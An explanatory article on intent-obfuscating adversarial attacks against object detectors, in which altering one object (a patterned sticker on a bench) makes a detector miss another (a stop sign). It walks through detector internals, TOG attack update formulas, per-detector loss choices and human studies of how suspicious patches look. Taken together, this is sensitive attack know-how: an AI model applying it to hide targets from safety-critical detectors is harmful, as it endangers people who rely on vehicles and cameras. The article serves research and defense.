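# Adversarial attacks on object detectors that hide the attacker's target

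## Object detectors and adversarial examples

An object detector is a computer vision model that lists the objects in an image. Each entry has a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance cameras depend on object detectors. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that causes the model to make a mistake.

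In an intent-obfuscating attack, the attacker alters one object (the perturbed object) to make the detector miss or misname another (the target object). Because the attacker leaves the target untouched, they can deny having aimed at it. Li and Shafto (2024) introduced the idea for object detectors in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*. In their example, a patterned sticker on a bench makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign. Whether such an attack has worked depends on what counts as a miss, which in turn depends on a few settings applied between the model's raw output and the final list of detections.

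### From pixels to a list of boxes

*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes an old detector that is easy to follow and that attack researchers have used a great deal. If a street photograph is scaled to 608 by 608 pixels, YOLOv3 divides it into three grids, with 19, 38 and 76 cells to a side, and proposes three boxes at every cell. That makes 3 × (19² + 38² + 76²) = 22,743 candidate boxes for a photograph that may show a dozen objects.

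Each candidate is a row of 85 numbers if the model was trained on COCO (Common Objects in Context), the standard dataset of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. Four give the position and size of the box. One is the objectness, an estimate of the probability that the box contains any object. The other 80 are class probabilities.

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a technical report on attacks, gives a candidate box's confidence as its objectness times its highest class probability. A box with objectness 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "stop sign" has a confidence of 0.72. The software discards every box whose confidence is below a set threshold, say 0.3, so it keeps this one. If the box's objectness falls to 0.3, its confidence falls to 0.24 and the software discards it, even though "stop sign" is still by far the most likely label.

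The threshold removes nearly all of the 22,743 candidates. Several of the remaining boxes are often around the same pedestrian, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this for the next remaining box. Spoiling only the best box on an object may not be enough for an attacker, because a slightly worse candidate can take its place. The attacker has to make every candidate that would have counted as finding the object fall below the threshold or change its label.

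YOLO26, a 2026 YOLO model from the company Ultralytics, works similarly. According to the Ultralytics documentation, it produces 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640-pixel image, each with one score per class and no separate objectness score, then applies the confidence filter and removes duplicates. A second output path learns to give a single box per object, skips duplicate removal and returns at most 300 boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presented this second path as the default, but the current documentation makes duplicate removal the default again because it is slightly more accurate. Two installations of the same model can therefore run different final steps.

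### When a box counts as correct

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes and labels in the dataset's annotations. They measure how well two boxes match using intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 50 pixels to the side of the other, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. Their IoU is therefore about 0.33, which passes a threshold of 0.3 but not one of 0.5.

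A reported box is usually counted as correct if its label matches the ground truth and its IoU exceeds the threshold (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, *ObjectSeeker*, 2022). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that have a correct box, so it drops when an attack hides an object.

Li and Shafto set both the IoU and confidence thresholds at 0.3. These low thresholds make it harder for an attack to count as successful. If an attack shifts the box on a stop sign by half its width, the sign still counts as detected at an IoU threshold of 0.3, but not at 0.5. An attack that lowers a confidence from 0.72 to 0.4 fails at a confidence threshold of 0.3 but succeeds at 0.5. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without both thresholds. Redmon and Farhadi cite an earlier finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from 0.5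 by eye, which suggests that the lower threshold is defensible.

Most papers on detectors report mean average precision (mAP). The average precision for a class is computed by ranking all its reported boxes in the dataset by confidence and averaging the precision over a range of recall levels. The mAP is the mean of these values over all classes, and the COCO version also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

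Mean average precision (mAP) is a poor measure of whether an attack hid one particular object. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, according to *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), so a validation set of 5,000 images contains about 35,000 objects, and losing one stop sign barely changes the score. Li and Shafto therefore set mAP aside and count success object by object. Redmon and Farhadi also complain that mAP depends only on the ranking within each class. If an attack cuts a stop sign's confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 but its box still ranks above all the false "stop sign" boxes, mAP does not change, even though a car whose software ignores detections below 0.3 would miss the sign.

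### Families of detectors

YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet are one-stage detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single pass over the image. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are two-stage detectors. In Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first scans the image and proposes regions. *Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the network gives each proposed region a probability of being an object or not. About 1,000 to 2,000 regions remain after this stage, according to *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022). The second stage labels them and adjusts their boxes. Cascade R-CNN adds further rounds of refinement.

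A one-stage detector has no such filter, so during training the many easy background candidates can outweigh the few that contain objects. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), which introduced RetinaNet, addressed this by giving easy examples less weight.

Whether a detector has one stage or two also affects which attacks work on it. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* that an earlier attack, DAG, makes a two-stage detector mislabel the regions it proposes. DAG cannot be used on a one-stage detector, which proposes no regions.

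The third family uses transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The first such detector was DETR, from Carion and colleagues at Facebook. It has a fixed number of slots (100 for COCO, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023)), and each slot outputs either one object or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one slot, so DETR learns not to report duplicates and needs no separate step to remove them. It also relates all parts of the image to one another, whereas YOLO relies mainly on local features, according to *Cost-Efficient Multi-Scale Fovea for Semantic-Based Visual Search Attention* (2026). That difference could matter for attacks that work from a distance.

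The families also differ in how they represent an empty box, and this determines which outputs an attacker must change to make an object vanish. The mAP figures for the first five detectors below are for the versions that Li and Shafto attacked, and the YOLO26 figures come from Jocher and colleagues.

| Detector | Family | How it marks an empty box | COCO mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | One-stage | Low objectness | 33.7 |
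| SSD | One-stage | "Background" class | 29.5 |
| RetinaNet | One-stage | "Background" class | 36.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | Low objectness, then "background" class | 37.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Two-stage | Low objectness, then "background" class | 40.3 |
| DETR | Transformer | "No object" class | Similar to Faster R-CNN |
| YOLO26 | One-stage | Low scores for all classes | 40.9 to 57.5, by model size |

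The first five date from 2015 to 2018, and practice has changed since. As of late 2026, Ultralytics recommends YOLO26, released in January, for new projects and lists YOLOv3 for legacy projects only. Its transformer option is RT-DETR, a faster descendant of DETR. Jocher and colleagues, who work for Ultralytics, call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. Their affiliation is a reason for some caution, but independent research is consistent with the claim. *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) uses YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11, YOLO26 and RT-DETRv2 as its standard detectors. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) reports that transformers' computing demands still limit their real-time use.

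The line between the families may not last. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, revised September 2026), a review, describes the forthcoming YOLO27, whose small models keep the older convolutional design while the larger ones switch to a transformer decoder. Li and Shafto's results come from detectors at least two generations older than those in use today, so their attacks may succeed more or less often against a current system.

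### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. The usual way to make one is to keep the model's weights fixed and change the image, which is the reverse of training. In training, the image stays fixed and the algorithm changes the weights. It computes a loss (a number for how far the output is from the right answer) and the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

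An attacker keeps the detector's weights fixed and changes the image. The loss measures how far the detector's output is from the output the attacker wants, for example a list of boxes without the stop sign. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, runs the detector again and repeats. The attacker can restrict the changes to the pixels of a bench and still use a loss that concerns the stop sign.

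Most work on adversarial examples limits how far the image may change. The most common limit is on the change to any single pixel, while others restrict the overall distance between the original and altered images or the number of altered pixels. In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and hard to see. Ten rounds of adjustment reduced the mAP of YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC, another standard dataset, from 83.43% to 0.31%. mAP is a fair measure here because the attack could change every pixel and aimed to make the detector miss every object.

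Li and Shafto confined the changes to the perturbed object and tested the attack with and without a cap of 0.05 per pixel. The cap lowered success only slightly. They treat the cap as a side issue, which makes sense because their disguise depends much more on where the change is than on how faint it is.

An adversarial patch has no cap on how much each pixel can change. The attacker picks a bounded region, fills it with any pixels, and can print the result and stick it on an object. The patch is visible, and the limits that matter are its size and position. A patch that covers 1% of a 640 by 640 image measures 64 by 64 pixels. Xiang and colleagues distinguish patches over the victim object, close to it and far away from it, because each position requires something different of the attacker. An intent-obfuscating attack can't use a patch over the target.

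### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the detector's weights to follow the gradient. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting, and one who can't see inside the detector is in the black-box setting. A black-box attacker can use transfer, making the perturbation on a model they do have and using it against another. In their survey of attacks, Chow and colleagues describe one that makes its perturbations on Faster R-CNN and uses them against SSD. The transfer is likely to work when the two detectors share a backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features.

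*TOG* also includes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to any image. Chow and colleagues optimised the pattern on the same YOLOv3 model, using 12,800 training images, and it cut that model's mAP from 83.43% to 14.16%. They call the attack black-box because applying the pattern takes no further computation on the detector. The result is weak evidence about what an attacker could do to an unknown model, since they optimised and tested the pattern on the same detector.

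Li and Shafto tested only the white-box setting, but this setting can apply to deployed detectors because Ultralytics and others publish their trained weights. If an operator runs one of these models unchanged, the attacker effectively has white-box access. If the operator has retrained it on private images, the attacker probably has to develop the attack on the public version and rely on it transferring to the retrained one.

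## What makes an attack hide its purpose

In Li and Shafto's bench example, the car misses the stop sign and hits a crossing pedestrian. When questioned, the man who put the sticker on the bench says that he meant no harm and that the sticker is art. Li and Shafto argue that the authorities would find it hard to prove intent, because the sticker is on the bench but affects detection of the sign.

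An attacker designs an intent-obfuscating attack both to disrupt a target object and to hide that this object was the target. In the story, the authorities know who made the sticker, can look at its pattern, and know that the car missed the sign. The man only needs them to doubt that he meant the car to miss it.

In Li and Shafto's experiments on COCO photographs, the perturbed object never overlapped the target. For example, changes to a sandwich made YOLOv3 miss a bottle, and changes to a sink made SSD label an oven as a microwave. Li and Shafto first presented the idea in 2023 at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, and few researchers seem to have built on it since. Hidden intent had been studied earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where one agent infers another's goal from its behaviour. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,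 2019) models a network defender who has to work out what an attacker is after while the attacker tries to keep it unclear.

### How it differs from a contextual attack

Researchers had made detectors fail by altering pixels outside the target object before Li and Shafto did. Any attack that does this is a contextual attack, whether or not the attacker wants to hide anything. Li and Shafto say their attack differs from earlier contextual attacks in its aim, method and results.

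Whether an attack hides its purpose depends mostly on its aim. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) describes a patch that stops a detector from finding faces without touching the faces themselves. It is meant to protect the privacy of people who happen to be in someone else's picture. The attack is contextual, but it does not obfuscate intent, because the patch would work just as well next to a notice explaining what it is for.

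Li and Shafto mention another way to hide intent besides altering a separate object. The attacker could show the detector an altered image while the system's logs record the original. An investigator who opened the logs would find an ordinary photograph in which the detector had missed a stop sign. With this method, the attacker could even alter the part of the image that shows the sign. However, the attacker would need control of the software between the camera and the logs, which the man with the sticker doesn't have. The investigator could also test for this kind of attack by running the logged image through the same detector, which would probably find the sign.

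Li and Shafto argue that altering a real object hides intent better than altering a region of background, a distinction that contextual attacks do not make. Their argument seems right for the bench, since people decorate benches, whereas a patterned rectangle on an empty road has no obvious innocent explanation.

Disguising an attack this way usually makes it less likely to succeed. Li and Shafto compared attacks on objects with attacks on arbitrary square regions, allowing for size and distance from the target. Across five detectors and three types of attack, choosing an object significantly lowered the success rate in 11 of the 15 combinations and raised it in only one. For vanishing attacks, the odds of success were about 42% lower on YOLOv3 and 54% lower on Cascade R-CNN, but 38% higher on SSD. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of results came from separate experiments and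 the squares could cover other objects as well as background. Li and Shafto also describe both kinds of attack as intent-obfuscating.

In a contextual attack, altering the target along with its surroundings is a very effective way to raise the success rate, but an attacker who wants to hide the target cannot do this. Li and Shafto therefore studied only factors that leave the target untouched, such as the size of the perturbed object and the detector's initial confidence about the target.

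### Four things an attacker can hide

An attacker may want to hide the alteration itself, who made it, its effect on the detector's output, or its target. Much of the research on inconspicuous attacks is about hiding the alteration. For example, Chow and colleagues add faint noise to images in *TOG*. Nobody will ask about the purpose of a change they haven't noticed, but if someone does notice it, the attacker will struggle to give an innocent reason for editing a camera's images.

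An attacker can also leave the alteration visible but make it look like something ordinary. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames for about $0.22 a pair and wore them in front of face-recognition models. Each of the three researchers who took part avoided recognition in at least 80% of the images, although one needed larger, more conspicuous frames against one of the models.

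Sharif and colleagues say that such attacks give the wearer "plausible deniability", meaning that someone who wants to protect their privacy can blame the failure on "error or chance rather than deliberate subterfuge". They chose spectacles partly because people naturally wear them, and they smoothed the colours to make the pattern look more natural. Li and Shafto count this as an earlier case of intent obfuscation. This disguise differs from the bench, though, because it fails as soon as someone recognises the pattern as adversarial. That person would then know that the frames are there to change how the system identifies the wearer's face.

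Even if an expert shows that someone optimised the pattern against a detector, the man with the sticker can still say that he was playing with how the detector recognises benches.

An attacker can stay anonymous without any machine learning, for example by putting up an adversarial sticker at night. An attacker who is sure of staying anonymous has much less reason to hide the target, so intent obfuscation is mainly useful to people who expect to be identified.

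Mislabelling can hide an attack's effect on the detector's output. Chow and colleagues write that it aims to "disguise its true intent", because the detector reports the same boxes with the wrong labels. In one of their examples, the detector labelled a person as a dog and the person's bicycle as a horse. A program that only counted boxes would not detect the attack, but a person watching the labelled video probably would, especially if the attacker chose the least likely labels. In the same photograph, that version of the attack made the detector label both the person and the bicycle as buses, with at least 95% confidence. The unchanged boxes may conceal that the detector has failed, but they do not conceal which objects the attacker targeted.

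Sharif and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of mislabelling, suggesting that a mislabelled face may arouse more suspicion than an undetected one. Their example is an airport checkpoint that compares faces with those of expected passengers and wanted people. A wrong match there could alert the staff, while an undetected face might not. Which view is right probably depends on what the operator checks the output against.

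An attack is intent-obfuscating if investigators still can't name the target with confidence after they have found the alteration and worked out that someone designed it to fool a detector. If they can name the target, the attacker was hiding something else. The spectacles don't qualify, because investigators can name the wearer's face as the target. Nor does an altered stop sign if the attacker kept a clean copy in the logs, because investigators can name the sign once they recover the altered image. The bench may qualify, because investigators may still be in doubt about the target.

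| Attack | What it mainly hides | Does the altered area overlap the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | The alteration | Yes |
| Patterned spectacles | That the pattern is an attack | Yes |
| Mislabelling with the boxes left in place | The effect on the output | Yes, in *TOG* |
| Altered image with the original in the logs | The alteration | It can |
| Privacy patch placed away from the face | Nothing, necessarily | No |
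| Patterned sticker on a bench | The target | No |

### Non-overlap and deniability

Li and Shafto establish non-overlap by comparing bounding boxes, so it describes only positions in the image. An attacker's ability to plausibly deny having a target depends on what other people believe. Li and Shafto write that a malicious actor can deceive "a human detective" into thinking that their actions were innocuous, but their experiments had no human participants.

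Whether a perturbation overlaps the target is separate from whether it reveals the target. Noise spread evenly over a whole image overlaps the target, but its position does not show which object the attacker chose. A large, garish pattern right beside a stop sign does not overlap the sign, but most people would suspect that the two were related.

The altered objects in the experiments were probably harder to explain away than the bench in the story. In the main results, the attack had no limit on how much it could change each pixel, so it could turn a black pixel white, and an object altered that much may well look tampered with. The attack also changed everything inside the object's bounding box. A box around a bench includes the pavement between its legs and part of the background, which a sticker on the bench could not cover.

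The capped version of the attack, which changed each pixel by at most about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, would look much less suspicious on a screen, but faint patterns are hard to print. When Sharif and colleagues altered whole faces digitally, they changed each pixel by an average of 1.7, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. They concluded that an attacker who printed such subtle changes would be unlikely to fool the system.

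An attacker who can edit the camera's images can make the change hard to see, and so has less need of the bench to hide the attack's purpose. Stickers probably need a pattern that passers-by can see, so an attacker who uses them can hide the purpose only if people take the pattern for art.

Deniability also conflicts with success. The attacks worked more often when the perturbed object was large and close to the target. With arbitrary squares, success rates were highest when the square's side was more than half the length of the image and the gap to the target was less than 5%. In a square photograph, a square that size covers over a quarter of the picture. An investigator would presumably connect such a large pattern with the stop sign beside it more quickly than they would connect a small pattern across the street with the sign. Li and Shafto measured how size and distance affect success,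 but nobody has measured how they affect suspicion, so it is unclear whether any combination gives the attacker enough success and enough deniability.

The detector's output may also reveal the target. If a car's log shows that it detected everything in the street except one stop sign, investigators know which object to ask about, though they would still have to prove that the attacker meant to hide it. An untargeted attack might give them less evidence, because it can cause errors all over the image. In one of Li and Shafto's examples, changes to a person made Faster R-CNN miss a kite and a baseball and report bananas that were not there. The kite was the target, but that would be hard to tell from the output. But false detections like these make it more obvious that something is wrong.

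### How suspicious adversarial patterns look to people

Sharif and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human participants can measure it properly. Several groups have since run such studies, most of which asked whether a pattern looks natural or real. That question only partly tests the claim that a sticker is art, because plenty of art looks unnatural.

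Ordinary adversarial patches usually look unnatural to people. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people viewed altered images one at a time and judged whether each was "natural and realistic". They said yes to 19.0% of the images with an ordinary patch, 77.3% of those with low-level noise, and 80.7% of those with the paper's own attack, which gives the pattern a natural style. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) found that research had concentrated on patches that people recognise easily, and called inconspicuous patches a much harder problem. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) says that even patches that start from a real picture often look unrealistic, and recommends designs that people would mistake for the scrawls and logos already found on objects.

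Newer patches against object detectors look more natural than earlier ones. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), 114 participants ranked patches for naturalness and placed the new ones above those from earlier work. Some preferred them to real images. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) reports a similar result from 40 participants. Both studies mainly compared adversarial patches with each other, so they don't show how a passer-by would react to one.

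Attackers can also make a patch nearly invisible, at least in a digital image. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine learning background looked at pairs of images and tried to tell which one had been altered. They found the new patch 4.2% of the time and a comparison patch 94.5% of the time. This is strong evidence for digital images, since most participants knew about adversarial examples and all of them could compare the altered image with the clean one. It is weak evidence about stickers, because a pattern this faint may not survive printing.

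The most detailed study is a follow-up on the spectacles. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to design frames that both fool a face-recognition model and resemble real designs. The researchers told 353 people that the study was for developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns, and asked them whether each of 20 frames was real or came from the algorithm. Participants marked the genuine designs as real 60% of the time, the new attack frames 47% of the time and frames made with the 2016 method 41% of the time. The gap between genuine and adversarial frames is smaller than one might expect, partly because the pictures were not photorealistic and people often doubted the genuine frames too.

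In the same study, harder attacks tended to produce less convincing frames. Participants marked frames as real 56% of the time when the frames only had to stop a model from recognising one person, and 40% of the time when they had to work for many people. They marked frames for physical use as real 43% of the time, compared with 51% for digital ones. The same may well be true of intent-obfuscating attacks, which are probably harder than attacks that cover the target because they have to affect it from a distance. If so, the pattern on the bench would have to be more conspicuous than a pattern on the sign.

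Only one of these studies asked people directly about suspicion. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) made a patterned umbrella that causes a tracking drone to fly too close to the person it is following. They first showed 200 people a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd on a day without rain, and 116 did not notice the umbrella. The participants then compared the adversarial umbrella with eight commercial ones. It tied for third most eye-catching, but only 10 people chose it as the most suspicious, and only 3 thought someone could use it for something illegal. Most of those who found it suspicious just thought the pattern was unusual.

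These numbers are encouraging for an attacker, but participants were judging the umbrellas against one another. If all 200 people had picked an umbrella at random, about 22 would have picked the adversarial one, and they could also pick none. A low count therefore shows that other umbrellas seemed odder. Xie and colleagues partly confirm this, saying that designs with recognisable images drew more suspicion. More importantly, nobody told the participants that a drone had just crashed. People may be much more suspicious of a strange bench at the scene of an accident than of a strange umbrella in a crowd.

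None of these studies asked people to guess an attacker's target, which is what Li and Shafto's claim is about. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a 13-minute online test of whether people notice altered images, with checks for colour blindness, comprehension and attention. Researchers could adapt it by showing participants a street scene with an adversarial pattern on a bench, telling them that a car missed the stop sign, and asking what they think the pattern's maker wanted. Other groups would see the same pattern on the stop sign, or a bench with ordinary decorations. Li and Shafto's claim would gain support if people judged the person who put the adversarial pattern on the bench about as innocent as the person who decorated it.

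## Defining the failure: vanishing, mislabelling and untargeted attacks

The pattern on the bench has to make the detector fail as well as look innocent. Li and Shafto tested three attacks, each meant to cause a different failure. A vanishing attack stops the detector from reporting a box for the target object. A mislabelling attack keeps the target's box but changes its label to one the attacker chose. An untargeted attack pushes the detector towards any error, rather than a particular outcome for a particular object.

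All three attacks use the same algorithm, Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), from the technical report by Chow and colleagues. They differ in the output the attacker aims for and the part of the detector's loss the attacker uses.

### Training in reverse

For a single image, one step of training is:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − α · ∂L(W, x, y)/∂W

W is the model's weights, t counts the steps, x is the training image, and y is the correct list of boxes and labels for x. L is the loss, ∂L/∂W is its gradient with respect to the weights, and the learning rate α sets how far the weights move.

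TOG fixes the weights and changes the image:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − α · sgn(∇ₓL(W, xₜ, y′))]

y′ is the output the attacker wants, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 changes by the same amount as one with a gradient of 5. Π then sets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Without a cap on the change, that range runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

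Li and Shafto ran the attack for 10, 50, 100 or 200 steps and chose the step size α so that the steps could add up to 1, which gives an α of 0.1 for 10 steps and 0.005 for 200. Either run could turn a black pixel white, but the longer one can change direction more often. They stopped at 200 steps because success rates levelled off. Chow and colleagues used ten steps of 0.008 with a cap of 0.031, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the cap on the fourth step.

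Li and Shafto took their detectors from MMDetection, an open-source toolbox whose models compute gradients only in training mode, when their weights can also change. To keep the weights fixed, they reset the model after every step, so that they always attacked the same detector they later tested.

The step above changes the whole image. For an intent-obfuscating attack, Li and Shafto changed only the pixels inside the perturbed object's bounding box. One way to write this is to add a mask M, which is 1 inside that box and 0 everywhere else:

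xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − α · M · sgn(∇ₓL(W, xₜ, y′))]

If the perturbed object is a bench and the target is a stop sign, the mask sets the step to zero at every pixel of the sign, so the sign never changes. The loss is not masked and still depends on the detector's output for the whole image. The algorithm therefore searches for a change to the bench that alters the output at the sign. This can work only if the detector's output at the sign depends on the bench's pixels.

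### Writing down the desired output

Suppose the detector reports a stop sign, a bench and a car. For a vanishing attack, y′ is this list without the stop sign's box and label. For a mislabelling attack, y′ has the same three boxes, but the stop sign's label is, say, "umbrella". In both cases the algorithm lowers the loss computed with y′ as the correct answer.

An untargeted attack uses the original list, y, and raises the loss:

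xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(W, xₜ, y))]

The only changes are the plus sign and the list. An attacker on the street has no ground truth, so Li and Shafto used the detector's output on the unaltered image as y.

Both targeted attacks keep the bench and the car in the desired output, so the loss rises if the detector stops finding them. The TOG vanishing attack instead uses an empty list as its desired output, aiming to make every object disappear. A "vanishing" result from Chow and colleagues therefore covers all the objects in an image, while one from Li and Shafto covers a single object.

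The untargeted formula treats the stop sign like any other object. If the attacker alters the same bench in the same photograph, the algorithm produces the same pattern whether the target is the sign or the car. Li and Shafto still picked a target in each image and checked afterwards whether the attack had disrupted it, so that they could compare success rates. An attacker who uses this method to hide a stop sign can choose which object to alter, but can then only hope that the sign is among the objects the detector gets wrong. Much of the disruption may be to the detection of the bench itself, since the attacker controls only its pixels.

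Other papers use the terms "hiding" or "disappearance" attack for a vanishing attack. An "appearing", "creation" or "fabrication" attack makes the detector report objects that are not there. Li and Shafto did not test fabrication separately, although their untargeted attacks sometimes produced false objects.

The same name can also cover different formulas. In the TOG report, the fabrication attack raises the full loss on the detector's original output. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow and colleagues use almost the same formula for their untargeted attack, with the ground truth in place of the detector's output. Their fabrication attack in that paper is the vanishing attack with the sign reversed, so it raises the objectness of boxes across the image. The "fabrication" results in the two papers therefore come from different attacks.

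### Which loss to attack

A detector's training loss is a sum of several parts. The box loss measures errors in position and size, and the class loss measures errors in the label. Some detectors also have an objectness loss, for errors about whether a box contains anything. An attacker can use the whole sum or only the part that matters for the intended failure. Li and Shafto made these choices:

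| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Objectness | Class | Objectness, class and box |
| SSD | Class, including background | Class | Class and box |
| RetinaNet | Class, including background | Class | Class and box |
| Faster R-CNN | Objectness of proposals, then class | Class | All losses in both stages |
| Cascade R-CNN | Objectness of proposals, then class in three later stages | Class in three later stages | All losses in all stages |

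The choice for YOLOv3 follows from how it is trained. Redmon and Farhadi assign each real object to one candidate box. A candidate with no assigned object has no correct position or label to compare with, so it contributes only to the objectness loss. When the attacker deletes the stop sign from the list, the sign's candidate no longer has an assigned object, so the attacker reduces the loss by lowering that candidate's objectness.

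This also explains an apparent disagreement between the two papers by Chow and colleagues. The TOG report uses the full loss for vanishing, and the later paper uses only the objectness loss, but the two are equivalent for YOLOv3. When the desired list is empty, no candidate has an object, so the box and class terms are zero. This leaves the objectness term multiplied by a constant. The constant has no effect because sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient.

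Deleting the sign from the list of real objects also affects the near-duplicate boxes around it. During training, YOLOv3 ignores a candidate box that overlaps a real object by more than 0.5 but is not the best match. Without the sign, these boxes no longer overlap a listed object, so they count as background and the attack lowers their objectness.

In a mislabelling attack the sign stays on the list, so by the same rule the loss leaves out the neighbours and changes the label of only one candidate. A neighbour still labelled "stop sign" could survive, which may be one reason mislabelling succeeded less often than vanishing in Li and Shafto's experiments. Li and Shafto attribute the difference to the "background" class, which is easier to reach than any particular object because it covers everything that COCO does not label. The two explanations are compatible, but only theirs applies to all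 five detectors.

SSD and RetinaNet have no objectness score for an attacker to lower. According to Li and Shafto, the class loss in these detectors covers "background" as well as the 80 COCO classes, so a vanishing attack makes the detector classify the sign as background. Vanishing and mislabelling attacks on these two detectors therefore use the same loss and differ only in the class that the attacker writes into y′.

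Faster R-CNN can miss an object in either of its two stages, and the vanishing attack acts on both. The mislabelling attack does not act on the first stage, the region proposal network, because the object's region has to reach the second stage to get a wrong label.

### A stop sign with a confidence of 0.72

Suppose YOLOv3 gives a candidate box on the stop sign an objectness of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "stop sign". Its confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the software discards boxes with confidence below 0.3. If the class probability does not change, the software discards this box once its objectness falls below 0.3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.33. The sign vanishes when the confidence of any neighbouring candidates on it also falls below 0.3.

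YOLOv3's objectness loss is a binary cross-entropy. For a candidate that should be empty, it equals −ln(1 − objectness), which is 1.61 at an objectness of 0.8 and 0.40 at 0.33. To lower the sign's objectness from 0.8 to 0.33, the attack therefore has to remove about three quarters of the loss on this candidate. A car that should still be detected, with an objectness of 0.9, contributes only −ln 0.9 = 0.11. At the start, the algorithm can therefore reduce the loss far more by hiding the sign than by raising the car's objectness.

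An attack that mislabels the sign as an umbrella has to meet more conditions. It has to keep the box roughly where it is and the objectness high. If the objectness stays at 0.8, the probability of "umbrella" has to exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 for the detector to keep the box under its new label. That probability also has to exceed the probability of "stop sign", which starts at 0.9.

A mislabelling attack that only partly succeeds can make the sign vanish. Suppose it lowers the probability of "stop sign" to 0.2 and raises that of "umbrella", the label the attacker wanted, to 0.35. "Umbrella" is now the most likely label, but the confidence is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, so the software discards the box.

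It can also leave the old label in place. Redmon and Farhadi let each class probability in YOLOv3 vary independently, so they need not add up to 1. "Umbrella" could reach 0.95 while "stop sign" stays at 0.9. Software that reports only the top label would then list an umbrella with a confidence of 0.76, but if it reports every label above the threshold, it would also list a stop sign at 0.72, and the car could still stop. In SSD the class probabilities add up to 1, so raising one must lower others.

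Li and Shafto's version of the mislabelling attack probably makes objects vanish more often than Chow and colleagues' original does. Chow and colleagues use the full loss with the labels changed, so the loss increases if the box drifts or the objectness falls. Li and Shafto use only the class loss, which does not penalise either change.

### Most-likely and least-likely labels

The difficulty of mislabelling also depends on the label the attacker picks. Chow and colleagues tested two extremes. The most-likely target is the class the detector ranked second for the object, such as "microwave" for an oven. The least-likely target is the class it ranked last, which might be "giraffe". Li and Shafto drew the new class at random. COCO has 79 wrong labels for any object, so most of their draws were probably closer to the least-likely target than to the most-likely one.

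An attack with a least-likely target has to raise a class probability from almost nothing, and it often produces some other wrong label instead. In the later paper, Chow and colleagues found that close to 100% of objects kept their box and got a wrong label, but under 80% got the chosen label, even though the attack could change every pixel. The success rate therefore depends on whether the attacker needs a particular label or just any wrong one. With most-likely targets, far fewer objects ended up with a wrong label that the attacker had not chosen.

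### What access to every pixel achieves

The original results date from 2020. In the TOG report, Chow and colleagues attacked whole images from PASCAL VOC and cut YOLOv3's mAP almost to zero. The later paper repeated the attack, with nearly the same result, and added Faster R-CNN. These are its mAP figures, in per cent:

| Attack | YOLOv3 | SSD (512-pixel input) | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
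| None | 83.43 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| Vanishing | 0.32 | 6.23 | 0.14 |
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Mislabelling, most likely | 3.15 | 2.53 | 2.14 |
| Mislabelling, least likely | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.74 | 2.64 |

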